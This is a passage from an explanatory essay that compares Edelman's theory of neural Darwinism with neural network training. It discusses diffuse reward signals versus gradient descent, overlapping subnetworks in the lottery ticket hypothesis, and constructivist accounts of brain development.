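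The error signals look like the instruction Edelman opposed. They set the direction in which each weight changes, and in image classification they come from labels that people supplied. Edelman's value signals only indicate that something good has happened, without specifying which movements or categories will emerge.

A diffuse reward signal can still change synapses in the direction of the gradient. Fernando and colleagues discuss Sebastian Seung's model of a synapse that releases its chemical signal at random. A reward raises the probability of release if it follows a release and lowers it if it follows a failure to release. Although every synapse receives the same reward, their combined changes follow the gradient of the average reward.

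The three-weight neuron shows how this is possible. Its output is −0.4 and should be 0.8, so all three weights should rise. Suppose that on each trial we nudge every weight up or down by 0.01 at random, keep all the nudges if the loss falls, and reverse them all if it rises. If the nudges are up, up and down, the output rises and the loss falls, so we keep the third nudge even though it is in the wrong direction. But over many trials each weight moves up three times out of four, so all three rise, as they do under gradient descent.

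A diffuse signal tells each connection less as the network grows. If a network had 266,000 equally important weights, each would move the right way only about 50.08% of the time, because the effects of all the others would obscure its own. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* describes the models from Edelman's group as hill-climbing algorithms, and gradient descent also improves a solution by small steps. The two methods differ more in how much information each connection gets from a trial than in the direction of learning.

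The brain may also use more error correction than Edelman allowed. *Brain-AI convergence* (Ohmae and Ohmae, 2026) argues that the neocortex and the cerebellum both learn from prediction errors. A structure called the inferior olive compares predicted with actual sensations and sends the error to particular cerebellar cells, whose recently active synapses then weaken. If that is right, gradient descent resembles learning in the brain more than it resembles Edelman's theory.

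### Separate groups and overlapping subnetworks

Neuronal groups can compete because they are separate. Edelman cites experiments on monkeys in which cutting a nerve or repeating a stimulus shifted the borders between areas of the cortex that respond to different patches of skin. The borders stayed no more than one or two cells wide, although the incoming fibers spread much further. He argued that competition between single neurons would instead have mixed together neurons that respond to different patches, and that the responding neurons form groups that do not overlap at any one time.

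Subnetworks overlap almost completely. Any given weight belongs to half of all possible masks, and dense training never separates one subnetwork from the rest.

Hidden neurons are a better match for neuronal groups, and Edelman allowed that single neurons could occasionally be units of selection. The lucky neurons in the parity task, which grew stronger because they started with the right connections, fit this description. But the results on neuron pruning showed that it is not enough to keep some neurons unchanged and remove the rest. This is a good reason for a selectionist theory with neuron-like units to let experience change the connections inside them, as Edelman's does.

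Edelman's theory has no counterpart to the way IMP identifies, after training, the connections that mattered and resets them to their earlier strengths. Experience repeatedly changed Darwin III's synapses, but nothing returned them to the strengths they had before. The nearest biological parallel is Jean-Pierre Changeux's theory, which Fernando and colleagues also discuss, that the developing brain grows more connections than it needs, then stabilizes the useful ones and loses the rest. That resembles ordinary pruning after training, in which the surviving weights keep their trained values. Winning tickets also require resetting the weights, which no brain does. The reset lets an experimenter test what a subnetwork could have done alone.

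### Who has made the comparison

Few writers have compared lottery tickets with the brain, and hardly any of them mention Edelman. Ohmae and Ohmae relate the lottery ticket hypothesis to the number of synapses in the brain and its pruning of weak ones. In *The Role Of Biology In Deep Learning*, Bain (2022) used IMP to make artificial networks sparse, as the brain's connections are. His tickets matched the full network with about 3% of the weights, while randomly pruned networks needed about 30%. But the sparse networks were not consistently better at classifying noisy images, so he rejected the idea that sparse weights alone make a network robust to noise.

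*Pruning as Evolution* (2026) comes closer to Edelman's mechanism. It treats groups of weights as populations that grow or shrink during training according to their contribution, and groups with persistently low fitness die out. Pruning therefore needs no separate decision about which weights to remove. *Unsupervised learning architecture based on neural Darwinism and Hopfield networks recognizes symbols* (2023) instead starts from Edelman's principles and builds an artificial network on them.

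Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, make the most direct claim about training. They describe the random initial weights as a pool of variation and gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies useful weights and diminishes others. They discuss Edelman's theory separately, in an appendix about the brain, where they call it and similar theories plausible but still speculative. In their view, gradient descent draws on this pool only once and cannot generate new variation where it is needed, which is why learning a new task destroys what a network learned before.

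Evolutionary biologists have similarly objected that Edelman's groups don't replicate and so are not strictly Darwinian. The evidence from the brain has also moved away from a single round of selection. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* (Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, 2017) points to repeated rounds in which the developing brain adds and loses neurons, and to the remodeling of synapses throughout life, and calls this more "constructivist" than the original selectionist accounts. *Theory of Connectivity* uses the same word for the rival theory of Quartz and Sejnowski, in which learning and the growth of new connections together build the brain's representations. An ordinary artificial network has all its connections from the beginning, so in this respect it resembles Edelman's theory more than theirs. Methods such as RiGL, which replace connections during training, are closer to the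 constructivist account.
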